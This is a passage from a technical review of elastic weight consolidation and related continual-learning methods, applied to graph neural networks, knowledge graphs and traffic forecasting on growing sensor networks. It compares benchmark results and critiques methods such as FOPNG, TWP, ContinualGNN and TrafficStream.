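### Restricting the direction of updates

A penalty lets every weight move but adds to the loss when it does, whereas orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) removes harmful directions from each training step. OGD stores gradients of the network's outputs on some old examples and subtracts from each new gradient the part that lies along them. To first order, the step then leaves those outputs unchanged. In the two-weight example, the stored gradient is (1, 1), so only movement along (1, −1) remains. This accounts for the interaction without a matrix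 of all weight pairs.

OGD measures directions as if all weights were on the same scale. Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025), in *ONG*, tried to improve it with the natural gradient. This multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which makes steps smaller in directions where predictions are more sensitive to the weights. They transformed both the new and the stored gradients this way, then applied OGD's usual projection. On 15 permuted MNIST tasks, average accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 82.7% for OGD.

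A likely reason is that the projection no longer protects the old outputs. Suppose the stored gradient is (1, 1) and the Fisher's diagonal is (1, 4). The transformed gradient is then (1, 0.25). A step at right angles to it, such as (0.25, −1), changes the old output by −0.75.

Garg and colleagues' method, Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent (FOPNG), performs the projection in the geometry of the Fisher matrix. If the columns of $G$ are the stored gradients, the aim is a step $v$ with $G^\top F_{\text{old}}\, v = 0$. They multiply the new gradient $g$ by

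$$P = I - F_{\text{old}}\,G\left(G^\top F_{\text{old}}F_{\text{new}}^{-1}F_{\text{old}}\,G\right)^{-1}G^\top F_{\text{old}}$$

and then by $F_{\text{new}}^{-1}$, and scale the result to a fixed length. $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are diagonal Fisher matrices for the old and new tasks. The method stores 80 gradients per task, which means 80 numbers per weight.

The published formula achieves this aim when $F_{\text{new}}$ is the identity matrix, but not in general. For a single weight with $G = 1$, $F_{\text{old}} = 1$ and $F_{\text{new}} = 2$, the condition allows no movement, but the formula gives $P = -1$, which moves the weight in the direction that increases the new loss. The experiments therefore test a related update rather than an exactly Fisher-orthogonal one.

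In those experiments, FOPNG beat EWC on three of the five benchmarks: Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-10 and Split CIFAR-100. It was about level with EWC on rotated MNIST and did poorly on permuted MNIST, perhaps because its tasks have little in common. FOPNG took about 40% to 80% longer to train than EWC, and its training time grows with the number of tasks. EWC may have been at a disadvantage because Garg and colleagues tried only four values of $\lambda$, from 10 to 400. The largest worked best on Split MNIST, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

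## EWC in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, such as papers connected by citations. The experiments described so far mostly used images, which a network classifies one at a time. A graph neural network predicts each node partly from its neighbours, so new edges can change an old prediction even if every weight stays at its anchor.

### How a graph layer works

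A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as word counts for a paper. Each layer then mixes a node's list with those of its neighbours. Wang and Wu (2020), in *Streaming Graph Neural Networks via Continual Learning*, use this layer, from a network called GraphSAGE:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(l)} \cdot \text{mean}\big(\{h_v^{(l-1)}\} \cup \{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

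Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is node $v$'s list of numbers after layer $l$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W^{(l)}$ holds the layer's weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. With two layers, a prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away. A graph convolutional network (GCN) replaces the mean with another fixed weighting. A graph attention network (GAT) computes how much each neighbour counts from the data.

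A graph neural network applies the same weights to every node, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the graph. A two-layer network with 128 input features, 256 hidden units and 40 classes has about 43,000 weights whether the graph has a thousand nodes or a million. The memory EWC needs therefore stays small as the graph grows, but no group of nodes has its own weights.

A new task on a graph can add new classes of node, as when a citation network gains papers from a new field. It can also add nodes and edges without changing what the model has to predict, as when a traffic network gains sensors. In a knowledge graph, which stores facts, a new task adds new facts.

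### When new edges change old predictions

The links between nodes don't prevent a program from computing the Fisher information. Yin, Sun and Wu (2025), in *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning*, treat the labels as independent once all the node features $X$ and edges $A$ are known. The Fisher information is then a sum over nodes:

$$F_i = \sum_{v} \mathbb{E}_{y_v}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y_v \mid X, A)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

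Each term depends on the node's whole neighbourhood, which extends as many edges out as the network has layers. This becomes a problem when the neighbourhood changes.

A new neighbour can change a node's output even when the network's weights stay fixed. Suppose a one-layer network with no nonlinear function averages the features of a node and its neighbours, then multiplies the mean by a single weight, $w = 1$. A node and its only neighbour both have the feature 1, so the output for the node is 1, and a positive output means "yes". If a new node with the feature −8 attaches to it, the output becomes (1 + 1 − 8)/3 = −2, and the answer changes to "no". EWC's penalty is still zero because the weight hasn't changed. The weight's stored importance is also out of date, because if the output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the node contributed 1 to the importance on the old graph and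 would contribute 4 on the new one.

In the Bayesian derivation, the penalty approximates the old loss as a function of the weights. New edges change that function, so the penalty then approximates the loss on the earlier graph instead of the current one.

Zhang, Song and Tao (2022), in *CGLB*, measured how much such edges matter. Their benchmark splits four large graphs into tasks of two classes each: 35 tasks for CoraFull, 20 for Arxiv and Reddit, and 23 for Products. They trained a two-layer GCN with the edges between tasks either removed or kept. Keeping them changes the neighbourhoods of old nodes, but it also lets information from old nodes reach new ones, which can reduce forgetting. These are the average accuracies in the task-incremental setting, where the network knows which two classes to choose between:

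| Data set | Edges between tasks | Sequential fine-tuning | EWC | MAS | Replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull | Removed | 58.0% | 78.9% | 93.0% | 90.6% | 95.2% |
| CoraFull | Kept | 60.9% | 73.9% | 93.6% | 90.9% | 95.4% |
| Arxiv | Removed | 61.7% | 78.8% | 88.4% | 86.7% | 90.3% |
| Arxiv | Kept | 57.7% | 67.6% | 88.5% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Reddit | Removed | 73.6% | 91.5% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
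| Reddit | Kept | 67.4% | 92.6% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Products | Removed | 67.6% | 90.1% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| Products | Kept | 60.4% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 88.9% | 87.6% |

EWC beat fine-tuning in every row, but it lost 16.5 points on Products when the edges were kept, and its average forgetting there rose from 0.7 to 25.2 points. With the same new edges, MAS had an average forgetting of only 0.2 points; its lower accuracy came from learning the new tasks less well. The edges therefore probably had little direct effect on old predictions in this benchmark, and most of EWC's extra forgetting came from weights that it allowed to move.

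### ContinualGNN: a penalty combined with replay

Wang and Wu's method, ContinualGNN, deals with changed neighbourhoods by retraining on the nodes they affect. When the graph grows, the method estimates how far each nearby node's representation has shifted under the current weights. Nodes whose representations shift by more than a threshold form a set $I$, which can include old nodes as well as new ones. In the example above, the old node's output moved by 3, so the method would probably select it.

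To avoid recomputing the whole network, the program starts from the changed nodes and spreads their influence outwards, averaging over neighbours at each step. It also keeps a small memory $M$ of old nodes. It samples these class by class and favours nodes whose neighbours have different labels, since they tend to lie near the boundary between classes. The full loss is

$$L(w) = \sum_{v \in M \cup I} \ell_v(w) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

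where $\ell_v$ is the loss on node $v$ and $w^{\text{old}}$ holds the weights from the previous time step. The program estimates $F_i$ by averaging squared gradients over the memory nodes alone, because going through the whole old graph at every step would take too long. This biases the importances towards nodes near class boundaries. That may even help, since the network is less likely to be certain about them and their gradients are less likely to vanish.

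Wang and Wu tested the method on four growing graphs: Cora (2,708 papers), Elliptic (31,448 bitcoin transactions, licit or illicit), DBLP (20,000 papers) and a synthetic graph of 3,072 nodes. The memory held 250 or 500 nodes. The table gives accuracy averaged over the time steps.

| Method | Cora | Elliptic | DBLP | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 77.24% | 79.11% | 64.67% | 66.44% |
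| ContinualGNN | 82.45% | 92.12% | 66.85% | 73.37% |
| Retraining on the whole graph | 84.43% | 94.11% | 66.99% | 75.69% |

On every graph, ContinualGNN came within about 2.3 points of retraining, and on DBLP each pass took less than a fifth of the time. The ablations used only the synthetic graph, whose structure changes abruptly at one time step and whose node features change at another. Replay and the penalty each improved accuracy alone, but combining them worked best, and the Fisher-weighted penalty beat a uniform one. However, the method needs old nodes, their neighbours and their labels, so it loses EWC's main advantage of not needing old data.

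### Protecting how the network uses its neighbours

Topology-aware weight preserving (TWP) stores no old nodes. Liu, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that a penalty should also protect the way a network combines information from neighbours. In a GAT, each node $v$ has a list $e_v$ of attention values, one per neighbour, which add up to 1. TWP gives each weight the importance

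$$I_i = \lambda_l \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right| + \lambda_t \left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} \sum_v \lVert e_v \rVert^2\right|$$

The first part measures how the weight affects the loss, and the second how it affects attention. The constants $\lambda_l$ and $\lambda_t$ set their relative influence. For networks without attention, such as GCNs, the method calculates artificial attention values from the nodes' representations and uses them only to measure importance. The penalty is $\sum_i I_i (w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$, with separate importances and old weights for every past task. A further term, $\beta \sum_i I_i$, penalises the importances of the current task during training, which encourages the network to leave some weights free for later tasks.

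The second part is close to MAS, applied to attention instead of the network's output. It gives almost no importance to weights that keep attention evenly spread, even though changing them could alter what the network attends to. For example, if a node gives two neighbours attention values of 0.5 each, the squares add up to 0.5, the lowest possible total. Shifting the values to 0.51 and 0.49 raises this total by only 0.0002, whereas the same shift from 0.9 and 0.1 raises it by 0.0162. Yin and colleagues also object that TWP takes one gradient for the whole graph, which loses information about local structure.

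Liu and colleagues ran an ablation with a GAT on CoraFull, split into nine tasks of five classes each, and Amazon Computers, split into five tasks of two classes each. They treat the version with only the loss part as EWC. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | CoraFull accuracy | CoraFull forgetting | Amazon accuracy | Amazon forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
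| Sequential fine-tuning | 51.6% | 46.1 | 86.5% | 12.3 |
| Loss part only (EWC) | 86.9% | 6.4 | 94.5% | 4.6 |
| Loss and attention parts | 88.6% | 3.7 | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| Full TWP | 89.0% | 3.3 | 97.3% | 0.6 |
| Joint training | 91.9% | 0.1 | 98.2% | 0.02 |

EWC alone accounts for most of the improvement. Over five runs, the attention part adds 1.7 points on each data set, which is about two standard errors on CoraFull and one on Amazon. Liu and colleagues fixed EWC's penalty strength at 10,000 for every data set but chose $\lambda_t$ and $\beta$ for TWP separately, so tuning may explain some of the gap.

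Zhang and colleagues found that TWP's advantage over EWC was less consistent. With the edges between tasks removed, TWP beat EWC by 13.3 points on CoraFull and 7.2 on Arxiv, tied with it on Products and lost by 4.1 on Reddit. MAS, which does not treat graph structure specially, beat TWP on all four datasets. With the edges kept, TWP led MAS by about 10 points on Products but trailed it on the other three. Much of TWP's advantage over EWC may therefore come from a better general measure of parameter importance.

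EWC's performance also depends on the type of graph neural network. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CoraFull, EWC scored 86.9% with a GAT, 84.5% with a GCN and only 68.9% with a graph isomorphism network, which combines neighbours' features by a different rule. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) criticises CGLB and the BeGin benchmark for testing only GCNs. The concern is reasonable, although CGLB does cover other networks in its appendix.

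### Class-incremental learning on graphs

EWC does much worse when it must choose among all the classes seen so far. These are Zhang and colleagues' average accuracies in that setting, with the edges between tasks removed:

| Data set | Sequential fine-tuning | EWC | Replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraFull | 2.9% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 80.6% |
| Arxiv | 4.9% | 4.9% | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Reddit | 5.1% | 10.6% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
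| Products | 3.4% | 3.3% | 24.5% | 71.5% |

A network that remembers only the last of 20 equally weighted tasks scores 5%, so EWC retained essentially nothing on Arxiv. Lim and Lee (2026), in *CoPE-CGL*, reran these benchmarks with a similar graph network. EWC scored 2.9% on CoraFull, 4.9% on Arxiv, 5.1% on Reddit and 14.2% on Products, while the same replay method scored 72.3%, 65.6%, 88.9% and 39.0%, respectively. EWC did better on CoraFull in the first study and on Products in the second, but neither result held in the other study. Replay's score on CoraFull also differed greatly between the two studies, so individual scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on the implementation and settings.

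EWC also failed when Zhang and colleagues classified whole molecules, where each example is a separate graph with no edges to the others, so links between nodes don't explain its failure. In the class-incremental setting, EWC reached 7.5%, compared with 5.4% for fine-tuning and 77.2% for joint training. EWC did much better on Tox21, which consists of twelve separate yes-or-no toxicity predictions scored on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. It raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.811, close to joint training's 0.826. EWC has the same strengths and weaknesses on images.

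Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in Graph Continual Learning?* that the CGLB benchmark reveals which task is being tested, because it tests each task on its own part of the graph. A program can identify the task every time by averaging the features of the nodes in that part and comparing the result with stored averages from training. It then only has to choose between that task's classes. EWC has no step for identifying the task, so it gains nothing from this leak and looks worse next to methods that exploit it.

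Cheng and colleagues instead tested on the whole graph seen so far. EWC's final accuracy was 15.9% on Products, 15.0% on Arxiv-23 and 13.8% on Arxiv, compared with 5.4%, 2.9% and 1.5% for a GCN with no protection against forgetting. On the four smaller graphs, EWC scored 1.7 to 7.2 points below the GCN on three and 0.6 points above it on the fourth. A much simpler method, which uses a pretrained language model to compare each node's text with a stored average for each class, worked better than EWC on those three larger graphs, reaching 52.6%, 38.8% and 36.5%.

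EWC also helps little when nodes arrive in small batches. In *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025), with batches of 50 nodes, it scored 18.6%, compared with 18.5% without protection against forgetting and 83.1% for joint training.

EWC did better when old classes reappeared in later tasks. Lim and Lee split three graphs by time, so that later tasks shared nodes, edges and classes with earlier ones. EWC raised average accuracy from 67.4% to 75.4% on Kindle, from 65.7% to 77.3% on DBLP and from 59.3% to 64.7% on ACM. Joint training reached 85.3%, 88.1% and 77.4%. EWC beat one replay method by 24 points on Kindle and matched it on ACM, though scores varied by several points over three runs. When old classes recur, the network can learn to distinguish them from new ones, which the penalty alone can't teach it.

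Yin and colleagues try to improve the penalty. EWC measures importance at the old weights, but they recompute the Fisher information at the current weights throughout training and include interactions between weights. They estimate the penalty directly, without storing the full matrix, and report better results than earlier regularisation methods on three graphs. However, their estimate uses only nodes from the current task, so it measures how much the weights matter for new predictions. A weight that matters only for old nodes could receive almost no protection.

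### Knowledge graphs and vectors for single entities

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Paris, capital of, France). TransE, a widely used model, learns a vector for each entity and each relation so that head plus relation lands near the tail: $h + r \approx t$. Training compares each true fact with a corrupted one, in which another entity replaces the head or tail. With $d$ for distance and $\gamma$ for a fixed margin, the loss is

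$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma + d(h + r,\, t) - d(h' + r,\, t')\big)$$

A graph neural network applies the same weights to every node, whereas most of TransE's parameters are in vectors that each belong to a single entity. Jhajj and Lin (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, tested EWC on FB15k-237, which has 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training facts. With 50 numbers per vector, the entities account for 98% of the model's 737,100 parameters.

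A fact's gradient affects only the vectors involved in it. An entity absent from the old data therefore has zero importance, and EWC lets it move freely, unless it happened to appear in a corrupted fact. This is mostly desirable, since no old fact mentions the entity, but it can still make old answers wrong. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, an old question has $h + r = 1$, and the correct answer is at 1.2. If a new entity moves from 5 to 1.1, it becomes the closest match, even though no protected vector has moved.

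The diagonal approximation also fits TransE poorly. Adding the same vector to every entity leaves all the distances unchanged, but EWC penalises the change. When importance is computed from the gradient of the margin loss, a true fact that already scores better than its corrupted version by at least the margin contributes exactly zero. Confident classifiers have a milder version of this problem, in which importance shrinks toward zero.

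### Forgetting on FB15k-237

Jhajj and Lin divided the facts by relation into four tasks of about 59 relations each and trained for 20 passes per task. They tested the model on link prediction, in which it ranks all entities as possible answers to an incomplete fact. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position, so always ranking it first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5. Forgetting is the average fall in MRR on the first three tasks, multiplied by 100. The table gives averages over five runs.

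| Method | Forgetting | Final MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 12.62 | 0.206 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 10.44 | 0.229 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1$ | 7.51 | 0.250 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10$ | 6.85 | 0.242 |
| Replay of random old facts | 13.78 | 0.196 |

Jhajj and Lin emphasise the result for a penalty weight of $\lambda = 10$, which cut forgetting by 46%, but $\lambda = 1$ gave the best final mean reciprocal rank. With the stronger penalty, the model retained slightly more of the old tasks but learned the new ones less well. Replay did worse than training with no protection against forgetting, but it kept only 500 of the roughly 68,000 facts in each task, so this is weak evidence against replay in general. The experiments didn't include joint training for comparison, so it is unclear how much the remaining forgetting reduces performance.

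In their slides, Jhajj and Lin describe the study as early work and observe that relation vectors appear more critical than entity vectors. This could be because each task has over a thousand facts per relation but only about nine per entity, so relations accumulate far more squared gradients. The importance of relations makes no difference in this split, however, because each relation occurs in only one task and later tasks give its vector no gradient. The forgetting comes from entity vectors that move to fit new relations, and EWC helps by keeping those vectors close to their earlier values.

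How the facts were split mattered more than which method was used. When Jhajj and Lin split them at random, so that most relations appeared in every task, forgetting under fine-tuning was only 2.81. EWC raised it to 3.9 with $\lambda = 1$ and 5.08 with $\lambda = 10$. They point out that EWC narrows the gap between the two splits, but this is partly because it does worse on the random one. It likely does worse there because later tasks contain more facts about the same relations, so ordinary training keeps improving the old answers while the penalty limits changes to the vectors. A knowledge graph that mainly gains new kinds of relation resembles the first split. EWC may do more harm than good on a graph that gains more facts of familiar kinds, which resembles the random split.

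## EWC in traffic forecasting on growing sensor networks

Road sensors count passing vehicles, and a traffic model uses the last hour of counts to forecast the next hour. Readings usually come every five minutes, so the model receives 12 numbers per sensor and predicts the next 12. The sensors form a graph whose edges join sensors that are close together, so a graph neural network can use nearby readings in each forecast.

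Agencies install new sensors every year, and traffic at the existing ones shifts as people change homes and workplaces, so each year of records is a separate task for the model. Retraining on the whole network every year takes time. Training only on the new sensors is faster but can make forecasts worse for all the others.

Researchers usually test each year's model on that year's traffic at every sensor, not on traffic from earlier years. Retaining old knowledge therefore improves test results only if it helps forecast current traffic, and forgetting shows up as larger errors at sensors left out of the latest training.

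### How TrafficStream chooses its training data

Chen, Wang and Xie (2021), in *TrafficStream*, combined EWC with a scheme for choosing which sensors to train on. They use a deliberately simple network as a stand-in for the larger ones in real traffic systems. It has a graph layer, a convolution that picks out patterns over time, and a second graph layer. A final layer combines the result with the original readings and outputs the forecast. Each graph layer computes

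$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(A\,H^{(l)}\,W_1^{(l)} + H^{(l)}\,W_2^{(l)}\big)$$

where $H^{(l)}$ has one row per sensor, $A$ holds the strengths of the edges, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The weights $W_1$ apply to the neighbours' data and $W_2$ to the sensor's own. Their size doesn't depend on the number of sensors, so last year's weights fit this year's larger network.

Each year's training starts from those weights and uses three groups of sensors:

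- **New sensors**, together with every sensor within two edges of them. Two graph layers carry information across two edges, so this smaller graph contains everything that affects the new sensors' forecasts.
- **Changed sensors**, the 5% of existing sensors whose traffic differs most from last year's, also with their surroundings.
- **Stable sensors**, whose traffic has changed least. Training on them is a form of replay, meant to preserve patterns the network already knows.

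To measure change, Chen and colleagues pass a week of data from each of the two years through last year's network, stopping before the final layer. For each sensor, they turn the resulting values into one histogram per year, $P$ and $Q$, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 for identical histograms and about 0.69 for histograms that don't overlap. If a two-bin histogram shifts from 50% in each bin to 90% and 10%, the result is 0.10.

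The choice of week is a weakness. Chen and colleagues use the last week of each year's data, which cover only 31 days, and the final fifth of those data is the test set. If they mean the last seven days of the record, nearly all of that week falls in the test period. Those readings only influence which sensors the network trains on, but an agency updating its model would not have them yet.

TrafficStream's design closely follows that of ContinualGNN, which Junshan Wang also co-wrote. Both combine change detection, replay and an EWC penalty. ContinualGNN favours replaying nodes near the boundary between classes. Forecasting has no classes, so TrafficStream replays the most stable sensors.

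### The smoothing term

Chen and colleagues call their EWC penalty a smoothing term. With $w^{\tau-1}$ for last year's weights, it is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\tau-1})^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{|X_{\tau-1}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\tau-1}} g(x)\,g(x)^\top$$

where $X_{\tau-1}$ is last year's data and $g(x)$ is the gradient of the forecasting loss on example $x$. The outer product $g g^\top$ is a full matrix, but the penalty uses only its diagonal, so $F_i$ is the average squared gradient, as in ordinary EWC. The formula also omits the usual factor of ½, so a given $\lambda$ pulls twice as hard as in the standard version.

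The formula's only anchor is last year's model, and its importances come only from last year's data. As written, it corresponds to online EWC with a decay factor of zero, unlike Huszár's penalty, which sums the importances from earlier tasks. In the one-weight example with equal importances, the first of seven years would have a 1.6% share in the final weight and the last year 50%. Summing the importances would give each year 14%.

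Importances computed from last year's data cover every older sensor, because the data set keeps only sensors that stay in the network once they appear. But the EWC term can fail to protect a traffic pattern that was absent last year. Suppose a road closure removes a pattern from the 2014 data. Weights that matter only for that pattern get no importance from 2014, so training in 2015 can change them freely, and the model may no longer predict the pattern well when the road reopens in 2016. Chen and colleagues explicitly include temporarily disappearing patterns in the knowledge they want to keep.

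With squared error, the largest errors produce the largest gradients, as with the badly forecast public holiday. In traffic, these errors often occur at busy sensors, so the penalty mainly protects the weights that matter for those sensors' forecasts. If a motorway forecast is off by 40 vehicles and a side-road forecast by 4, each 10% of the true flow, the motorway contributes 100 times as much to the penalty on a weight that affects both forecasts equally. The usual score, the mean absolute error (MAE), also favours busy roads, but it would count the motorway's error only ten times as much as the side road's.

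If a program treats an hour of readings from the whole network as one example, gradients from different sensors can also cancel before squaring, as gradients from different examples do within a batch.

### Results on PEMSD3-Stream

Chen and colleagues built a data set called PEMSD3-Stream from California's highway monitoring system, PeMS. It covers the north-central part of the state from 10 July to 9 August each year from 2011 to 2017. The sensor network grows from 655 sensors to 871, adding 12 to 71 a year. The table gives the MAE in vehicles per five minutes, averaged over the seven years, and the total training time. All four methods use the same simple neural network.

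| Training after 2011 | 15 minutes ahead | 30 minutes ahead | 60 minutes ahead | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 13.98 | 15.12 | 17.46 | 319 s |
| New sensors only | 13.51 | 15.05 | 18.24 | 418 s |
| TrafficStream | 12.79 | 13.97 | 16.37 | 461 s |
| All sensors (yearly retraining) | 12.76 | 13.92 | 16.33 | 1,233 s |

Training only on new sensors gave worse 60-minute forecasts than not updating the model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, which was especially severe in years such as 2015, when the new sensors had unusual patterns. TrafficStream closed nearly all of the gap with yearly retraining.

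The retrained model also started each year from the previous year's weights, so it was fine-tuned sequentially on all sensors, with no penalty or replay. It was still marginally more accurate than TrafficStream. TrafficStream's advantage in this experiment was speed. The frozen model trained only in the first year, which took 319 seconds. If that year took equally long for every method, TrafficStream needed about 142 seconds for its six updates and retraining needed about 913, more than six times as long.

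The type of network also affected the results. With yearly retraining, a more elaborate graph network, STSGCN, reached 14.76 on 60-minute forecasts, compared with 16.33 for the simple network. STSGCN took 12,076 seconds to train and was slightly worse than TrafficStream on 15-minute forecasts.

In the ablation, removing both replay and the smoothing term gave the worst forecasts. Using either one reduced the error, replay more than smoothing, and using both worked best. Chen and colleagues reject a uniform penalty as too crude but don't report testing one, so the ablation supports restraining the weights but doesn't show that Fisher weighting is the best way to do it.

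### Which successors keep the penalty

Most later methods still select sensors or update only part of the model, but many preserve old knowledge by other means. *Pattern Expansion and Consolidation on Evolving Graphs for Continual Traffic Prediction* (2023) introduced PECPM, which stores representative traffic patterns in a bank. It adds patterns when the network changes and consolidates the old ones without needing detailed data from earlier graphs. In *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a version that keeps an EWC term with a strength of 0.001. This value doesn't necessarily make the penalty weak, because importances computed from squared error depend on the units of the data.

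*Knowledge Expansion and Consolidation for Continual Traffic Prediction With Expanding Graphs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STKEC, a method that estimates which data most influence the model and consolidates old patterns in a learned memory. When Yin and colleagues describe their version of STKEC, they list the memory and the selection step but no weight penalty.

*An incremental learning based framework for non stationary traffic* groups neighbouring periods with similar traffic statistics and then applies online EWC, which can carry estimates of parameter importance from one update to the next.

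Lee and Park (2024), in *Continual Traffic Forecasting via Mixture of Experts*, object that TrafficStream fits one model to every traffic pattern. They group sensors with similar traffic and give each group its own forecasting model. Each group also has a second network that learns to reconstruct a week of readings. This network helps match new sensors to a group and generates artificial versions of old data for replay. To preserve earlier patterns, Lee and Park use a consolidation loss based on these reconstruction networks instead of EWC's penalty on individual weights.

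EAC, which Chen and Liang (2024) introduced in *Expand and Compress*, goes further and freezes the main network after the first period. Each sensor has a prompt, a short list of trainable numbers that the model adds to that sensor's input. When the sensor network grows, new sensors get new prompts, and training changes only the prompts. Freezing the weights is like putting an infinitely strong penalty on changing them, but the model can still adapt through the prompts.

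The number of prompt values grows with the number of sensors, so Chen and Liang compress the prompts. They write the table of prompts as a product $AB$, where $A$ has six numbers per sensor and all sensors share $B$. This saves parameters, but any change to $B$ can affect the forecasts at old sensors, even though the main network is frozen.

Chen and Liang compared these methods on PEMSD3-Stream, on Chinese air-quality stations (growing from 1,087 to 1,202) and on a wind farm (growing from 103 measuring points to 134). They ran every experiment five times and reimplemented the core of STKEC because its code was unavailable. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) for forecasts twelve steps ahead, which weights large errors more heavily than the MAE does.

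| Method | Traffic | Air quality | Wind power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first period | 27.73 | 41.96 | 11.02 |
| Fine-tuning on new sensors | 36.77 | 39.62 | 5.76 |
| Fine-tuning on all sensors | 26.64 | 39.33 | 5.76 |
| TrafficStream | 26.98 | 39.54 | 5.86 |
| STKEC | 26.73 | 40.11 | 5.72 |
| EAC | 24.17 | 38.22 | 5.46 |

EAC was the most accurate on all three data sets. Part of its advantage may come from the prompts themselves, which let the model treat each sensor differently, unlike the shared weights of the other methods. TrafficStream was slightly less accurate than unprotected fine-tuning on all sensors on all three data sets, though the differences are within the variation between runs.

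Newer methods have mostly moved away from penalising weights. *A General Spatio-Temporal Backbone with Scalable Contextual Pattern Bank* keeps the main network fixed during updates and expands a bank of patterns. For cities with a fixed set of locations, *Distribution-aware Online Continual Learning for Urban Spatio-Temporal Forecasting* (Wang, Roy and colleagues, 2024) tunes a small adapter for each location and replays a few recent readings.

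*TEAM* (Kieu, Kieu and colleagues, 2024) retrains only on new sensors, their neighbours and changing sensors, a selection much like TrafficStream's. *CoMemNet* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) also trains on a selection of sensors, but its loss contains only the forecasting error. It finds sensors that need updating by comparing the current network with a slowly moving average of its weights. A compact memory carries information from year to year, although the paper reports that this memory doesn't consistently reduce forgetting.

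### EvoXXLTraffic: nine districts and up to 27 years

PEMSD3-Stream covers one district for seven summers. Yin and colleagues built a larger benchmark, EvoXXLTraffic, from nine PeMS districts, with records spanning up to 27 years, from 1999 to 2025. Its sensors can arrive, disappear and return. PEMS05, the smallest district in the first year, grows from 6 sensors to 572, and PEMS04 grows from 1,266 to 4,110.

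Each yearly task uses the first 31 stored days, and the model again predicts one hour from the previous hour. Yin and colleagues tested 13 methods on PEMS04 and PEMS05 and seven of them, including TrafficStream, on the other districts. Their version of TrafficStream keeps the original network, replay and regularisation, and carries its state from year to year. It selects sensors using only the training data, which avoids the problem with the test week.

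The table gives the MAE over the full hour for the most relevant methods. A sensor is "new" if it was absent the year before. Plain retraining here starts from random weights every year, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

| Method | PEMS04, all | PEMS04, new | PEMS05, all | PEMS05, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 22.08 | 18.69 | 11.92 | 10.37 |
| Fine-tuning on new sensors | 23.74 | 17.80 | 13.96 | 10.04 |
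| Fine-tuning on all sensors | 21.39 | 18.02 | 11.52 | 9.98 |
| TrafficStream | 22.01 | 18.29 | 13.71 | 10.23 |
| PECPM | 20.76 | 17.32 | 13.47 | 10.00 |
| STKEC | 22.52 | 18.81 | 12.11 | 10.41 |
| EAC | 24.51 | 22.31 | 14.06 | 12.44 |
| Repeating the last reading | 27.75 | 23.54 | 15.27 | 13.24 |

Measured across all sensors, unprotected fine-tuning on all sensors had a lower error than TrafficStream in all nine districts, by 0.22 to 2.19 vehicles. TrafficStream beat fine-tuning on only the new sensors in eight districts, so its selection and protection do help the sensors that such training leaves out. Measured on new sensors alone, TrafficStream did worse than fine-tuning on only the new sensors in every district, and it beat fine-tuning on all sensors only in PEMS07 and PEMS12.

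The speed advantage also shrank. On PEMS04, the complete TrafficStream run took 39.9 minutes, compared with 46.4 for fine-tuning on all sensors and 104.3 for retraining from scratch. The times include loading and testing, and the methods used different batch sizes, so they don't measure the saving in training alone. Still, an agency that chose TrafficStream over fine-tuning on all sensors would save about six minutes over 24 yearly tasks and get less accurate forecasts.

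TrafficStream's large deficit on PEMS05 comes mostly from the early years. From 2018 to 2025, its MAE was 10.64, compared with 10.28 for fine-tuning on all sensors. Combined with the full averages, these figures imply MAEs of about 15.6 and 12.3, respectively, for the years before 2018. PECPM and fine-tuning on new sensors show the same pattern. Training on a selection of sensors may work badly when the whole network has only a few, although STKEC also selects data and did not have this problem.

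### Why fine-tuning on all sensors needs so little protection

Training on new data from every current sensor each year protects the model from forgetting any of them. The test also covers only current traffic. An EWC penalty can therefore help only by preserving older knowledge that improves current forecasts, and it can hurt by keeping weights near values that suited last year's traffic.

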